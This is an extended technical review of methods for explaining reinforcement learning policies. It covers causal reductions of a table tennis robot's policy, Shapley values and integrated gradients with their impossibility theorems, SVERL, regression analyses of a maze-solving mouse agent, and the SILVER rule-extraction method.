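The agent trained for 3 million time steps, or roughly 30,000 episodes, in about 10 hours on one processor. To explain the resulting policy, the researchers ran ten million episodes with random shifts to the pressure commands, the same number as for each pendulum policy. These episodes took about 3,400 core-hours, compared with 150 for the pendulum. Fitting the nonlinear maps took another five hours on a large graphics processor.

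Nobody could collect ten million strokes on the real arm. Büchler and colleagues needed about 14 hours for 15,676 strokes, including the arm's returns to its starting position. At that rate, ten million would take more than a year of continuous play, whereas the endurance test of PAMY2 lasted 25 days.

The method therefore needs a simulator, and air-pressure muscles are hard to simulate because their response depends on temperature and on their recent movements. Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, report the first successful transfer of policies from simulation to a four-joint arm of this type, including a table tennis policy. They trained a neural network on recordings of the real PAMY2 to imitate its muscles and tendons. A conventional physical model was substantially less accurate, even with 37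 of its parameters fitted to the same recordings. The TCR experiment predates this result, and its findings concern a policy on a simulated arm, which might respond differently from the real arm to the same pressure commands.

### What the linear weights show

With 30 variables at each of 150 time steps, a linear map has 4,500 weights. The largest are just before and during the period when the racket usually meets the ball. Kekić and colleagues count this as a success for linear TCR, because timing and position around contact should decide whether a return succeeds. But they object that the weights show when a variable matters without showing which of its values are good.

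A linear map has 150 weights for each joint angle, one per time step, so it can represent any pattern in time, including an effect that reverses halfway through the stroke. But each weight is a single slope that averages over all the angles the joint takes at that time step. As with the linear controller, a joint whose middle angle is best can therefore get a weight of zero, or a positive or negative weight if most of the recorded angles lie on one side of the best one.

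A linear map can therefore also be wrong about which moments matter. A weight near zero at step 60 may mean only that the joint has to be in a middle position then. The large weights around contact are evidence that those moments matter, but the small weights elsewhere are poor evidence that the rest of the stroke is unimportant.

### What the curves add

nTCR replaces each slope with a curve made of 32 kernels, which brings the number of weights to 144,000. The researchers draw two kinds of conclusion from the resulting heatmaps, about the arm's movement and about the balls.

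The arm swings mainly around joint 0. Episodes go well when this joint swings back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives. They go badly when the joint swings forward too early. This pattern makes physical sense, and in their own experiments with the real arm, Guist and colleagues saw the robot learn to draw back and build up momentum before striking.

A linear map could express this finding too, because it is mostly about timing, which linear maps handle well. Backward angles are negative, so a negative weight on joint 0 early in the stroke and a positive one at contact would raise the estimate when the arm is first back and then forward. An early forward swing would correctly lower it. When discussing the linear maps, the researchers do not say whether the weights on joint 0 had this pattern.

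Joints 1 and 2 give a better reason to use curves. Around the time of contact, angles near 45 degrees contribute most to $Z$, and larger angles lower it most. An angle near 45 degrees holds the racket fairly high and far out, while larger angles bring it lower and closer to the base. Both joints can move between about −90 and 90 degrees, so the best angle is inside the range rather than at either end, and a single weight can't represent that. A negative weight would be enough if the joints were almost always at 45 degrees or more at contact, because the effect would then only fall over the angles that occur. A histogram of the angles at contact would show whether this is the case.

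The maps for the ball show that balls are harder to return if they travel further towards the outer edge of the table or bounce closer to the net. Kekić and colleagues write that the second pattern would be hard to deduce from linear weights. Their claim needs an explanation, because the second pattern is a trend in one direction.

The ball's height is one example. If balls fly at similar speeds, those that land near the net bounce early. At the average moment of the bounce, a ball that has already bounced and a ball that is still falling can be at the same height, so height at that step does little to distinguish them. A few steps earlier, a low ball will bounce early, and a few steps later, a high ball has already bounced. The linear weights would therefore switch from positive to negative within a few steps, and a reader would have to work out that both signs reflect where the ball lands.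 In a heatmap of height against time, the path of an early-bouncing ball can appear as a continuous band of one colour, which is easier to recognize.

The maps show the ball's sideways position only coarsely. The axis in the slides by Kekić and colleagues runs from −3.87 to 3.38, presumably in metres, so each kernel is about 23 cm wide. Büchler and colleagues recorded balls from a ball gun on fixed settings, and those within reach of the racket varied sideways by about 40 cm. If the simulated balls vary by a similar amount, the maps can distinguish little more than the outer side from the inner side.

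### A good racket height depends on the ball

Knowing which values are good on average is not enough to play table tennis. A high racket is right for a high ball but wrong for a low one, and nTCR's additive maps cannot show this interaction. The finding that the racket should be high and far out is an average over all the balls in the data, so applying it to every ball would make the policy worse.

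Another training method from the same research group suggests a way to measure the missing part. *Hindsight States* (Guist, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) pairs one recorded arm movement with many virtual balls and computes the reward that each ball would have produced. An analyst could pair one high and one low recorded stroke with high and low virtual balls, then take the mixed difference of the four mean returns, as for the ball's side and spin.

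### Zeros after the end of an episode

TCR needs episodes of equal length, so the researchers padded each episode with zeros up to step 150. At step 110, the values for a hit are therefore usually zeros, while those for a miss are still the real positions of the arm and the ball. A kernel centred near zero can use this difference to tell hits from misses without any information about how the arm moved. Linear weights can do the same, though less precisely, if a variable's average among the misses is not zero.

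Colours and weights after about step 90 may therefore reflect either good arm positions or the fact that the episode is already over. This also affects the linear finding about timing, because the episodes with the earliest hits turn into zeros during the period when the weights are largest. The zeros cannot explain large weights before those hits. The researchers do not discuss the problem, but they could test for it by refitting both maps to only the first 90 steps.

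### Four hundred missed balls

To check the maps, the researchers plotted where 400 missed balls passed relative to the racket. More passed above the racket than below, and more on the side towards the outer edge of the table than on the inner side. They consider this consistent with the maps for the ball and for joints 1 and 2.

The comparison is visual, without counts or a statistical test, and it supports some of the findings better than others. The plot shows directly that the policy tends to hold the racket too low and too far in when it misses, which agrees well with the maps for joints 1 and 2. A ball that passes above the racket is not necessarily a high ball, though, since the racket may have been too low. The plot is weaker evidence that outer balls are harder, because it contains no hits. If most balls came in on the outer side, most misses would be there too, even if all balls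 were equally difficult. The plot doesn't test the claim about the net, since it doesn't show where the balls bounced. A stronger test would compare mean returns for balls that bounce near the net and balls that bounce further away, like the comparison for the pendulum's starting angles. The researchers already have the episodes for it.

They also give no figure for how well the map predicts the return, and their published numbers suggest that the variables on display contribute very little. The fitted link is

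$$\hat{Y} = 0.0013\,Z + 0.5964$$

and the slides by Kekić and colleagues show maps for six variables with colour scales that end at 0.01 for one and at 0.0025 or less for the others. Even if all six variables had their most favourable values at all 150 steps, $Z$ would rise by only about 2.8 and the estimated return by less than 0.004. Missing the ball by another centimetre costs more than that. This calculation assumes that the slides and the paper show the same fit and that nobody rescaled the values for plotting. If so, the colours may still point in the right direction, but the six variables account for almost none of the difference between a good return and a miss.

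### Causes and associations in the ball maps

The random shifts change the arm's movements, but they cannot change the ball's path before the arm touches it, and the recording stops at the first touch. The maps for the ball must therefore come from comparing episodes with different balls, so they do not show the effect of an intervention. As with the pendulum's starting angle, the consistency loss does not guarantee that tau will capture such differences.

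An association can still be causal if the ball is chosen at random. In Büchler and colleagues' training procedure, the computer picks one of 100 recorded flights at random for each episode and replays it until the racket makes contact. If the simulated task works the same way, nothing else in the episode influences the choice of ball, so the flights cause any difference in mean return between them. But the experiment would not show which feature of a flight is responsible. A ball that bounces near the net may be hard to return because of its height or its speed when it reaches the arm, and the map has to divide the credit among six correlated position and velocity variables. The ten million episodes would also contain only 100 different flights, which is a small sample for learning what makes a ball difficult.

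### Readability, images and discrete actions

Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that linear TCR is simpler to train and that its weights are easier to read. They argue that it is still too limited for complex control tasks, because explaining a table tennis policy requires knowing which values of a variable lead to success as well as when the variable matters. But a full kernel-based explanation of this policy takes 30 heatmaps for tau alone, while a linear one takes 30 lines on a chart.

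The approach depends on variables that are meaningful on their own, such as a joint angle, but an agent with a camera receives pixels. An 84-by-84 image has 7,056 pixels, so a map with 32 kernels over 150 steps would need about 34 million weights. The curves would also be hard to interpret, because a bright pixel may belong to the ball in one episode and to a lamp in another. The researchers suggest preparing the image data first, for example with segmentation, which divides an image into objects, or with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the policy's output.

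Shift interventions also assume continuous actions, since an experimenter can add 0.1 to a pressure command but not to "move left". The researchers see no fundamental obstacle and propose shifting the continuous numbers from which the policy computes its choice. For example, if a policy scores "left" and "right" equally and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, adding 0.2 to the score for "left" raises its probability from 50% to about 55%. The omega map would then show the effect of making an action more likely at a given moment, rather than the effect of taking it.

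## Shapley values and integrated gradients applied to agents

Targeted Causal Reduction produces one explanation for all of a policy's episodes. Many attribution methods instead take one state at a time and divide an output, such as the action or the expected return, among that state's variables. Shapley values and integrated gradients are two of the best known. Both can capture nonlinear effects, such as a U-shaped effect that a single weight would miss, but their values are not slopes, and someone who reads them as slopes can be wrong half the time.

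### Dividing a result between two variables

In the earlier ball example, the return is 1 if side and spin agree and 0 if they differ, so it averages 0.5 over the four equally common cases. When a ball arrives on the right with right spin, the return is 1. The Shapley value divides the 0.5 above the average between side and spin.

It does so by revealing the variables one at a time and recording how the expected return changes. Learning the side first changes nothing, because half the balls on the right have matching spin. Learning the spin then raises the expected return from 0.5 to 1, so in this order the spin earns all the credit. In the opposite order the side earns it all. The Shapley value is the average over the orders:

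$$\phi_{\text{side}} = \tfrac12\left[v(\text{side}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac12\left[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{spin})\right] = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.25$$

Here $v$, the **characteristic function**, gives the expected return when only the listed variables are known. The spin also gets 0.25. If the ball arrived on the right with left spin, each variable would get −0.25. The credit for "right" therefore depends on the spin, which is impossible in an additive map.

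A policy needs a value for every variable, so the analyst has to decide how to fill in the unknown ones. SHAP, a popular Python package for computing Shapley values, uses values from the data and ignores how the unknown variables relate to the known ones. This is called the marginal characteristic function. Beechey and colleagues instead use the conditional characteristic function, which averages over the states the policy visits that match the known values.

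In the linear controller, the second position is always half the first, and the return depends only on the first. Marginal Shapley values give the second position no credit because the formula for the return does not use it. Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally because each position determines the other.

The marginal version also evaluates the function at combinations that never occur, such as a first position of 1 and a second of −0.4. A formula is still well defined at such inputs, but a neural network can respond unpredictably to them. *ReShap* (2026), which applies Shapley values to policies with many features and actions, warns that naive masking of features can make attributions unreliable for this reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper using Shapley values state which version it computes.

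### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients start from a baseline input $x'$, for example all zeros, and move in a straight line to the actual input $x$. At each point on the way, the method measures how steeply the output rises with variable $j$. It then multiplies the average steepness by the distance that the variable has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + s(x - x')\big)\,ds$$

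For $f = x_1^2x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients give 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. Shapley values with the same baseline give each variable 1/2, because $f$ is zero unless both variables are set to 1.

Integrated gradients requires a differentiable function. A policy network is differentiable, but the return of an episode also depends on a simulator that may not be, so an analyst would usually apply the method to the policy or to a network that estimates the return.

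### What completeness and linearity require

An attribution method is **complete** if its credits add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. For the matching ball, 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 − 0.5. Game theorists call this property efficiency. A method is **linear** if it obeys the linearity axiom, which means that the credits for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of the credits for each function.

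Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy both conditions, and they also give no credit to a variable that the function ignores. Together these properties determine the credits for any additive function $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

where the expectation is over the baseline distribution. The curve $f_j$ can have any shape, so obeying the linearity axiom does not limit a method to straight-line effects, as the credit for the pendulum's angle already showed.

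Because the reduction map of nTCR is additive, the formula gives the marginal Shapley value of a variable at one time step as the height of its curve minus the curve's average. Each vertical strip of an nTCR heatmap therefore shows the Shapley value for every value the variable can take, offset by that average.

If $f_j$ is a straight line with slope $w$, the credit is $w(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the variable's average, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes for SHAP. Even here, the credit and the slope can have opposite signs. When $w$ is positive and the variable is below average, the credit is negative, although raising the variable would raise the output. But an analyst can recover $w$ by dividing the credit by $x_j - \mu_j$.

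### A positive credit where more is worse

With a curve, this correction no longer works. The linear controller's return from a start at $x$ is $-\tfrac53x^2$. If the baseline is uniform on [−1, 1], the average return is −5/9, and the credit for the starting position is

$$\phi(x) = -\tfrac53x^2 + \tfrac59 = -\tfrac53\left(x^2 - \tfrac13\right)$$

Shapley values and integrated gradients averaged over the baseline agree on this, since there is only one variable to receive the credit.

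| Start $x$ | Credit | Slope of the return |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | +0.29 | +1.33 |
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +0.29 | −1.33 |
| 0.577 | 0 | −1.92 |
| 0.8 | −0.51 | −2.67 |

At $x = 0.4$ the credit is positive, but moving further right lowers the return. At $x = 0.577$ the credit is zero even though the return falls at a rate of about 1.9 per unit moved to the right, so zero credit does not mean that position is irrelevant. The starts 0.4 and −0.4 have the same credit, although the object should move left from 0.4 and right from −0.4.

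Suppose a reader takes a positive credit to mean that a higher $x$ would be better and a negative credit to mean that a lower one would. For starts spread evenly over the interval, this reader gets the direction right exactly half the time. Each start has a mirror image on the other side of the target with the same credit but the opposite slope, so the reading is right for only one of the two.

The baseline can also change the sign of the credit. Integrated gradients with a single baseline at the target, $x' = 0$, give a start at 0.4 a credit of −0.27 instead of +0.29. Both numbers are correct because a start at 0.4 is worse than a start at the target but better than the average start.

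If an analyst plots the credit for many starts against $x$, the plot will show the upside-down U and the direction of the effect at each position. Summarizing the credit by feature loses this information. The average credit over the baseline is zero, the same as the weight in a linear map. The average absolute credit is 0.43, which shows that position matters but gives no direction. Beechey and colleagues prove a general form of this cancellation. With their conditional characteristic function, a feature's average contributions to an action's probability and to an estimate of the return are always zero over the states the policy visits.

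Plots of attributions over time can also be misread. Saulières describes work that computes SHAP values for every state of an episode and plots each feature's importance over time. For a controller that starts at position 1 and moves to 0.5 and then 0.25, such a curve for the predicted return would rise from −1.11 to +0.14 to +0.45. The curve would correctly show the situation improving, but its sign would change even though moving left would raise the return at all three positions.

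### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that, for many models, no rule can extract the direction from the credits.

They treat interpretation as a test. Someone sees the credits for one input and has to decide between two claims about the model, for example that its output rises as a variable increases near that input, or that it falls. The test has two success rates, one for models where the output rises and one for models where it falls. Tossing a coin gives rates of 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0, so guessing always yields a total of 1. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class. If the class is rich enough and the attribution method is complete and linear, then for every test

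$$\text{worst success rate on rising models} + \text{worst success rate on falling models} \le 1$$

At 0.4, the controller's return is decreasing and its credit is 0.289. A different system, whose return is $0.722x$, has a return that increases everywhere. With the same baseline, its average return is zero, so its credit at 0.4 is also $0.722 \times 0.4 = 0.289$. A test that uses only the credit must treat the two systems alike, so making it more accurate on one makes it less accurate on the other.

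The slope can take any value. Suppose the function follows a line of any slope through the height 0.289 at $x = 0.4$ between 0.3 and 0.5, and equals −0.032 everywhere else. Its average over [−1, 1] is zero whatever the slope, so the credit at 0.4 is always 0.289. Completeness and linearity fix only the difference between the function's value at a point and its average, so they don't constrain its shape around that point.

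This argument assumes that the class of models is rich enough to allow almost any behaviour near the input together with a compensating change elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The argument also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input, since the compensating change has to be made there. The paper also has a result on attributions with the wrong sign, like the one at 0.4.

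The theorems show that complete and linear methods can fail to do better than guessing, but not how well they do on ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues note, however, that many interpretability methods have also failed in practice.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model many times. To find out whether moving right from 0.4 helps the controller, an analyst can compute the return at 0.4 and at 0.5. The return falls by 0.15, so a step of that size does not help. A question about a whole neighbourhood of inputs with many variables takes many more evaluations.

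Plotting the credits for many starting states works for a similar reason. The theorem applies to a reader who sees the credits for only one input, but a plot over many starting states contains the function's values at all of them, up to a constant.

The amount of computation depends on whether the analyst queries the policy or the return. One query to a policy network takes a fraction of a second. One query about the return requires running an episode, or averaging over many if the environment is random. At 100 episodes per query, 20,000 queries would take two million episodes. Kekić and colleagues ran ten million for each of their policies, so the remedy is feasible where TCR is, although each new question may need new episodes. Their shift interventions are also queries about the return, since they involve changing an action and measuring the effect on the return.

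The theorems do not apply in two cases. In a linear model, the credit determines the slope, as the formula $w(x_j - \mu_j)$ shows. An analyst interested only in infinitesimal changes can use the gradient, which gives the correct slope of −1.33 at 0.4. The gradient is less helpful for larger moves, because a small step left from 0.4 improves the controller's return, but a step of more than 0.8 overshoots the target so far that the return is worse than at 0.4.

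The first exception is of little use for a complicated policy. According to the blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), guarantees for explainable AI tend to exist only in simple settings where nobody needs an explanation. Linear models fit that description well.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

For an agent, an analyst also has to decide which function to explain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, criticized earlier researchers for applying SHAP to an agent's value function, which estimates the return from each state, as if the result explained how well the agent performs. Their framework, SVERL, now has a separate characteristic function for each of three targets:

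- **Behaviour:** the probability of an action, or the average action if actions are continuous, when the agent knows only some features.
- **Outcome:** the return the agent actually gets if it has to act on those features alone in the state being explained, and acts normally everywhere else.
- **Prediction:** the best estimate of the return that an observer can make from those features, while the agent sees everything and acts as usual.

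A small gridworld shows that information about the agent's position can change an observer's prediction of the return without changing the return the agent gets. The agent receives −1 for each move and +10 at the goal, and the best action is North in every square. The return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper squares. An observer who doesn't know the agent's position predicts 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5. But an agent that could not see this coordinate would still go north and get 8, so the coordinate's contribution to the outcome is zero.

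In noughts and crosses, by contrast, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every square contributes zero to the predicted return. Yet when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent must see the opponent's two marks to block it. SVERL gives these two squares the largest contributions to the outcome.

The linear controller makes the differences in shape visible. Keep the baseline uniform on [−1, 1], so that the average push is zero. If the controller loses sight of its position for one step, it does not push, and its return from $x$ drops from $-\tfrac53x^2$ to $-\tfrac83x^2$. Seeing the position is therefore worth $x^2$. (Under the full SVERL definition, it would lack the information every time it was in that state, so it would never move again and its cost would be infinite.)

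| Target | Credit for position | At $x = 0.4$ | At $x = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | $-0.5x$ | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Outcome, for one step | $x^2$ | +0.16 | +0.64 |
| Prediction | $-\tfrac53(x^2 - \tfrac13)$ | +0.29 | −0.51 |

The position has a linear effect on behaviour, a U-shaped effect on the outcome and an inverted-U effect on the prediction, and none of the three credits assigned to it is the slope of the return. At 0.8, the object is far from the target, which makes seeing the position valuable and the prediction low.

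### The value of knowing a coordinate

SVERL includes a worked example that has more than one feature but can still be checked by hand. In a gridworld with five squares, the agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. The best policy is to go east from square 1 and north from everywhere else. Each action gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives +10, and an impossible move gives -1 and leaves the agent where it is.

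In square 1, an agent that knows its horizontal coordinate $x$ goes east and gets a return of 6. If it knows only its vertical coordinate $y$, it could be in square 1 or square 2, and the policy spends twice as much time in square 2. It therefore goes east with probability 1/3 and wastes two moves on average, for a return of 4. With no information it goes east with probability 1/7, wastes six moves on average, and gets 0. The Shapley values are

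$$\phi_x = \tfrac12\left[(6 - 0) + (6 - 4)\right] = 4, \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac12\left[(4 - 0) + (6 - 6)\right] = 2$$

so $x$ contributes twice as much as $y$, and the two add up to the full difference of 6.

In square 2 the return is 7 with full information, 6.83 with none and 6.5 with $y$ alone. Revealing only $y$ lowers the return because it raises the probability assigned to square 1, which makes the agent more likely to try to go east. The contribution of $y$ is −0.17, and that of $x$ is +0.33. When *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* removes features in every state instead of one, and averages over the states the policy visits, the contributions are 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$.

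These values measure what information is worth to the agent. A contribution of 4 for $x$ does not mean that a larger $x$ would raise the return by 4, or at all. The values are useful for deciding which sensor to protect on a robot, but deciding where to place the robot at the start requires a different measure.

### Limits and cost

Beechey and colleagues state that Shapley values measure statistical contributions and do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. They warn that people build explanations that go beyond what the values support, and give an example from their own work. In their 2023 paper, they explained at length why a taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more than its horizontal one, but the two values had been swapped by accident. The explanation sounded plausible because it relied on a few terms in the Shapley sum and overlooked the rest.

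They recommend treating such a story as a hypothesis to test. In Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines contributed negatively to the outcome, which suggested that seeing these squares made the agent more likely to open them. A second calculation, of each square's contribution to the probability of opening it, supported this.

Calculating exact Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ sets of known features, and each set requires an average over states. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit for exact values. The table tennis robot's 22 state variables would give about 4.2 million sets for each state.

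Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to do most of this work. One learns how the agent would act with some features hidden, and another learns to output the Shapley values for any state. Explaining outcomes requires a further network that estimates returns for every combination of state and hidden features. They prove that the method gives exact Shapley values for behaviour if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best fit. The method reduces the computation needed but doesn't change what Shapley values mean, so the difficulties with signs remain. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses Shapley values as a first step towards building a simple model of the policy.

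### A different question

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the impossibility theorems only show them failing at a job they were never meant to do. In game theory, Shapley values measure how much each player contributes to what the coalition earns, and even a critical paper, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describes them this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes two versions for models. The interventional version, which uses the marginal characteristic function, measures how the prediction would change if a feature took its baseline value. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once the feature's value is known. Neither version measures how the prediction would change if the feature were slightly larger.

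In SVERL's dice game, the Shapley question is the useful one to ask. The agent has two dice and may re-roll either or both. After each turn the game ends with probability one half, and the agent wins if the total is at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 contributes −0.22 to the predicted return and the 6 contributes +0.23. In every state of this game, a die has a negative contribution exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

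The sign of the Shapley value is a reliable guide here because the Shapley value compares the die's actual value with a typical one, which is nearly the same as comparing it with the random value a re-roll would produce. With the linear controller, a push moves the object only a little, so an analyst has to compare neighbouring positions instead. The same credit formula can therefore be a useful guide to action in one environment and misleading in another.

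The reply correctly describes what the numbers mean, but it limits their use. Someone who wants to repair a policy usually wants to know what to change, and *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) observes that this is the core question in many applications. It divides the credit for moving from the current input to a chosen alternative with a better output, so the analyst must choose the alternative first. The word "interventional" can also mislead, because it refers to replacing an input to the model, and the environment does not respond to that replacement. A shift intervention on an action, by contrast, changes every later state.

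Other researchers accept Shapley values but reject the usual characteristic function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews what it calls critical flaws in the definition used by SHAP and describes corrected scores. Shapley values depend on the characteristic function, so the flaws of one definition need not affect another. But the impossibility theorems apply to any replacement that is still complete and linear.

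### Credit that belongs to a pair

Shapley values respond to interactions but divide the credit for them among individual variables, so a reader cannot tell a joint effect from two separate ones. In the matching game, side and spin each got 0.25 for a ball on the right with right spin. Suppose that in a second game, being on the right earns 0.5 and right spin independently earns another 0.5. The same ball again returns 1, the average is again 0.5, and each variable again gets 0.25. But if both variables switch to left, the return stays at 1 in the matching game and drops to 0 in the second game.

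Shapley interactions give credit to groups of variables as well as to single ones. For two variables, the interaction is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{side}) - v(\text{spin}) + v(\emptyset)$$

which is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$ in the matching game and $1 - 0.75 - 0.75 + 0.5 = 0$ in the other. In the matching game the whole difference from the average now belongs to the pair, and neither variable gets anything alone.

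Ordinary Shapley values capture the interplay between features poorly, according to *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, by the developers of shapiq, a software package that computes these values for any machine-learning model. SVERL and its faster approximation assign credit only to single features. Extending them to interactions looks straightforward in principle, since interactions can use the same characteristic functions for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. For the table tennis robot, though, this would add 231 pairwise credits to the 22 single-variable credits in every state. A pair's credit for one state also has the same weakness as a single variable's, because it compares the state with an average and does not give the direction in which to move.

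## Simple models fitted to an agent's choices

Shapley values explain one state at a time. To describe a whole policy, an analyst can instead record what the agent does in thousands of situations and fit a simple model that predicts its choices. As the linear controller showed, choices can be much simpler to predict than the returns they lead to, so linear models are more likely to fit choices than returns.

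### A mouse between the cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023), in *Behavioral Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, looked for properties of the maze that predict which of the two it does.

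They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that contained a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Guessing the more common outcome every time would be right in 71.4% of them. To do better, they used logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j d_j$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the mouse gets the cheese, and the $d_j$ are distances in the maze. The right-hand side is linear in the distances, so increasing any one of them either always raises $p$ or always lowers it.

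Of 11 variables tried one at a time, six beat the baseline, with accuracies from 73.2% to 77.5%. All six had negative weights, meaning that the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the distance is short. A regression on all six reached 84.1%, but only three variables kept a clearly negative weight:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
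- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

These three variables alone reached 82.4%, so a linear map of well-chosen variables predicts the outcome fairly well. But much of the nonlinearity is already built into the distances. As with the controller's distance from its target, a single negative weight on a straight-line distance can express that a middle position is best. The number of steps is even more complicated, because it depends on the layout of all the walls.

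### Why the weights change sign

Dan Braun, a reader of the team's earlier post on the same network, warned against interpreting the weights of correlated features, since "even the sign may be misleading". The worry was reasonable. The two distances between the decision square and the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. The variance inflation factor measures how much such a correlation increases the variance of a fitted weight, and for two variables with correlation $r$ it is

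$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.886^2} \approx 4.65$$

Grietzer and Turner report variance inflation factors of 4.64 and 4.66 for these two distances, above the usual warning level of 4. Because the distances are correlated, the roughly 4,200 mazes in each training set give estimates of their separate effects only about as precise as 900 mazes would if the distances were uncorrelated.

Correlation between inputs, such as the pendulum's angles at neighbouring time steps, can make weights unstable even if every effect is linear. It is thus a second cause of instability, besides the curvature that changed the linear controller's weights.

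The weights in the maze regressions moved a good deal as the researchers added variables:

| Variable | Three variables | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −1.41 | −2.18 | −2.65 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.58 | −1.21 | −0.91 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.42 |
| Cheese to corner, steps | | +1.10 | +0.04 |
| Decision square to top-right block, straight line | | | +1.24 |
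| Accuracy | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

The number of steps from the cheese to the corner has a negative weight on its own and a positive one in company. Grietzer and Turner treat the positive weight as a statistical artifact and decline to interpret it. The geometry suggests another reading, which they did not test. In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner runs through the decision square, so

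$$\text{steps(cheese, corner)} = \text{steps(cheese, square)} + \text{steps(square, corner)}$$

When the regression holds the steps from the square to the cheese fixed, a longer path from the cheese to the corner can only mean that the corner is further from the square. A positive weight then means that the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is far away, which is quite plausible. This would also explain the last column, where a direct measure of the distance from the square to the top-right block has the positive weight and the weight on the steps variable drops almost to zero. A weight's sign can therefore flip when the regression includes other distances, because "more steps" and "more steps with the other distances fixed" describe different mazes.

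The researchers checked the stability of their three main variables by refitting the regression to 200 random subsets of the variables. The weights on the two distances between the square and the cheese never changed sign. The weight on the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times, and the weights on the other variables did so much more often. In the first batch of runs, dropping either of the two distances between the square and the cheese reduced the accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the pattern of signs was the same, but dropping the straight-line distance between the square and the cheese no longer reduced the accuracy.

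Editing mazes by hand gave better evidence. When the researchers lengthened the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the network reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese. This edit separates path length from straight-line distance, which are correlated in the regression data. It also avoids a weakness in the regression's outcome variable. The mouse moves partly at random, so a longer path gives it more chances to go astray after it has chosen the cheese, which may explain some of the weight on steps. Edits to the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results, so Grietzer and Turner have only weak confidence in that third variable.

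These details matter for the theory that the agent assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts rewards that take longer to reach. Under this theory, the agent's choices should depend on the number of steps, not on straight-line distance, so an effect of straight-line distance would count against it. The evidence for such an effect is stronger for the distance from the cheese to the corner than for the distance from the square to the cheese.

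### A curve that may never turn back

In reply to another reader, the team published heatmaps showing how often the mouse reached the cheese for each horizontal and vertical offset of the cheese from the corner. The mouse always succeeded when the cheese was in the block used in training, and succeeded less often when it was farther away. The team described the relationship as nonlinear.

The effect of distance on success is nonlinear, but nothing in the team's description suggests that it is non-monotonic, with success rising again at larger distances. Such a reversal would be hard to see, however. The smallest of the five-by-five bins held 35 mazes, which gives its success rate a standard error of up to eight percentage points. Large offsets also occur only in large mazes, so the heatmaps mix the effect of distance with that of maze size. On this evidence, the maze agent shows a curved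 effect whose direction a linear map gets right.

### SILVER and the boundary between two actions

In the maze study, the researchers thought of the variables themselves. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, introduced a more automatic method, later known as SILVER, which turns a network into a readable rule for choosing between two actions. It has five steps:

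1. Run the trained policy and compute the Shapley values of every variable in each state it visits, which gives one list of credits per state.
2. Sort the lists into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find lists that are about equally far from the centres of two clusters.
4. Look up the states these lists came from and treat them as lying on the boundary between the two actions.
5. Fit a linear function to the boundary states. Its sign determines the action.

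One test was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. For a policy trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the result was

$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018$$

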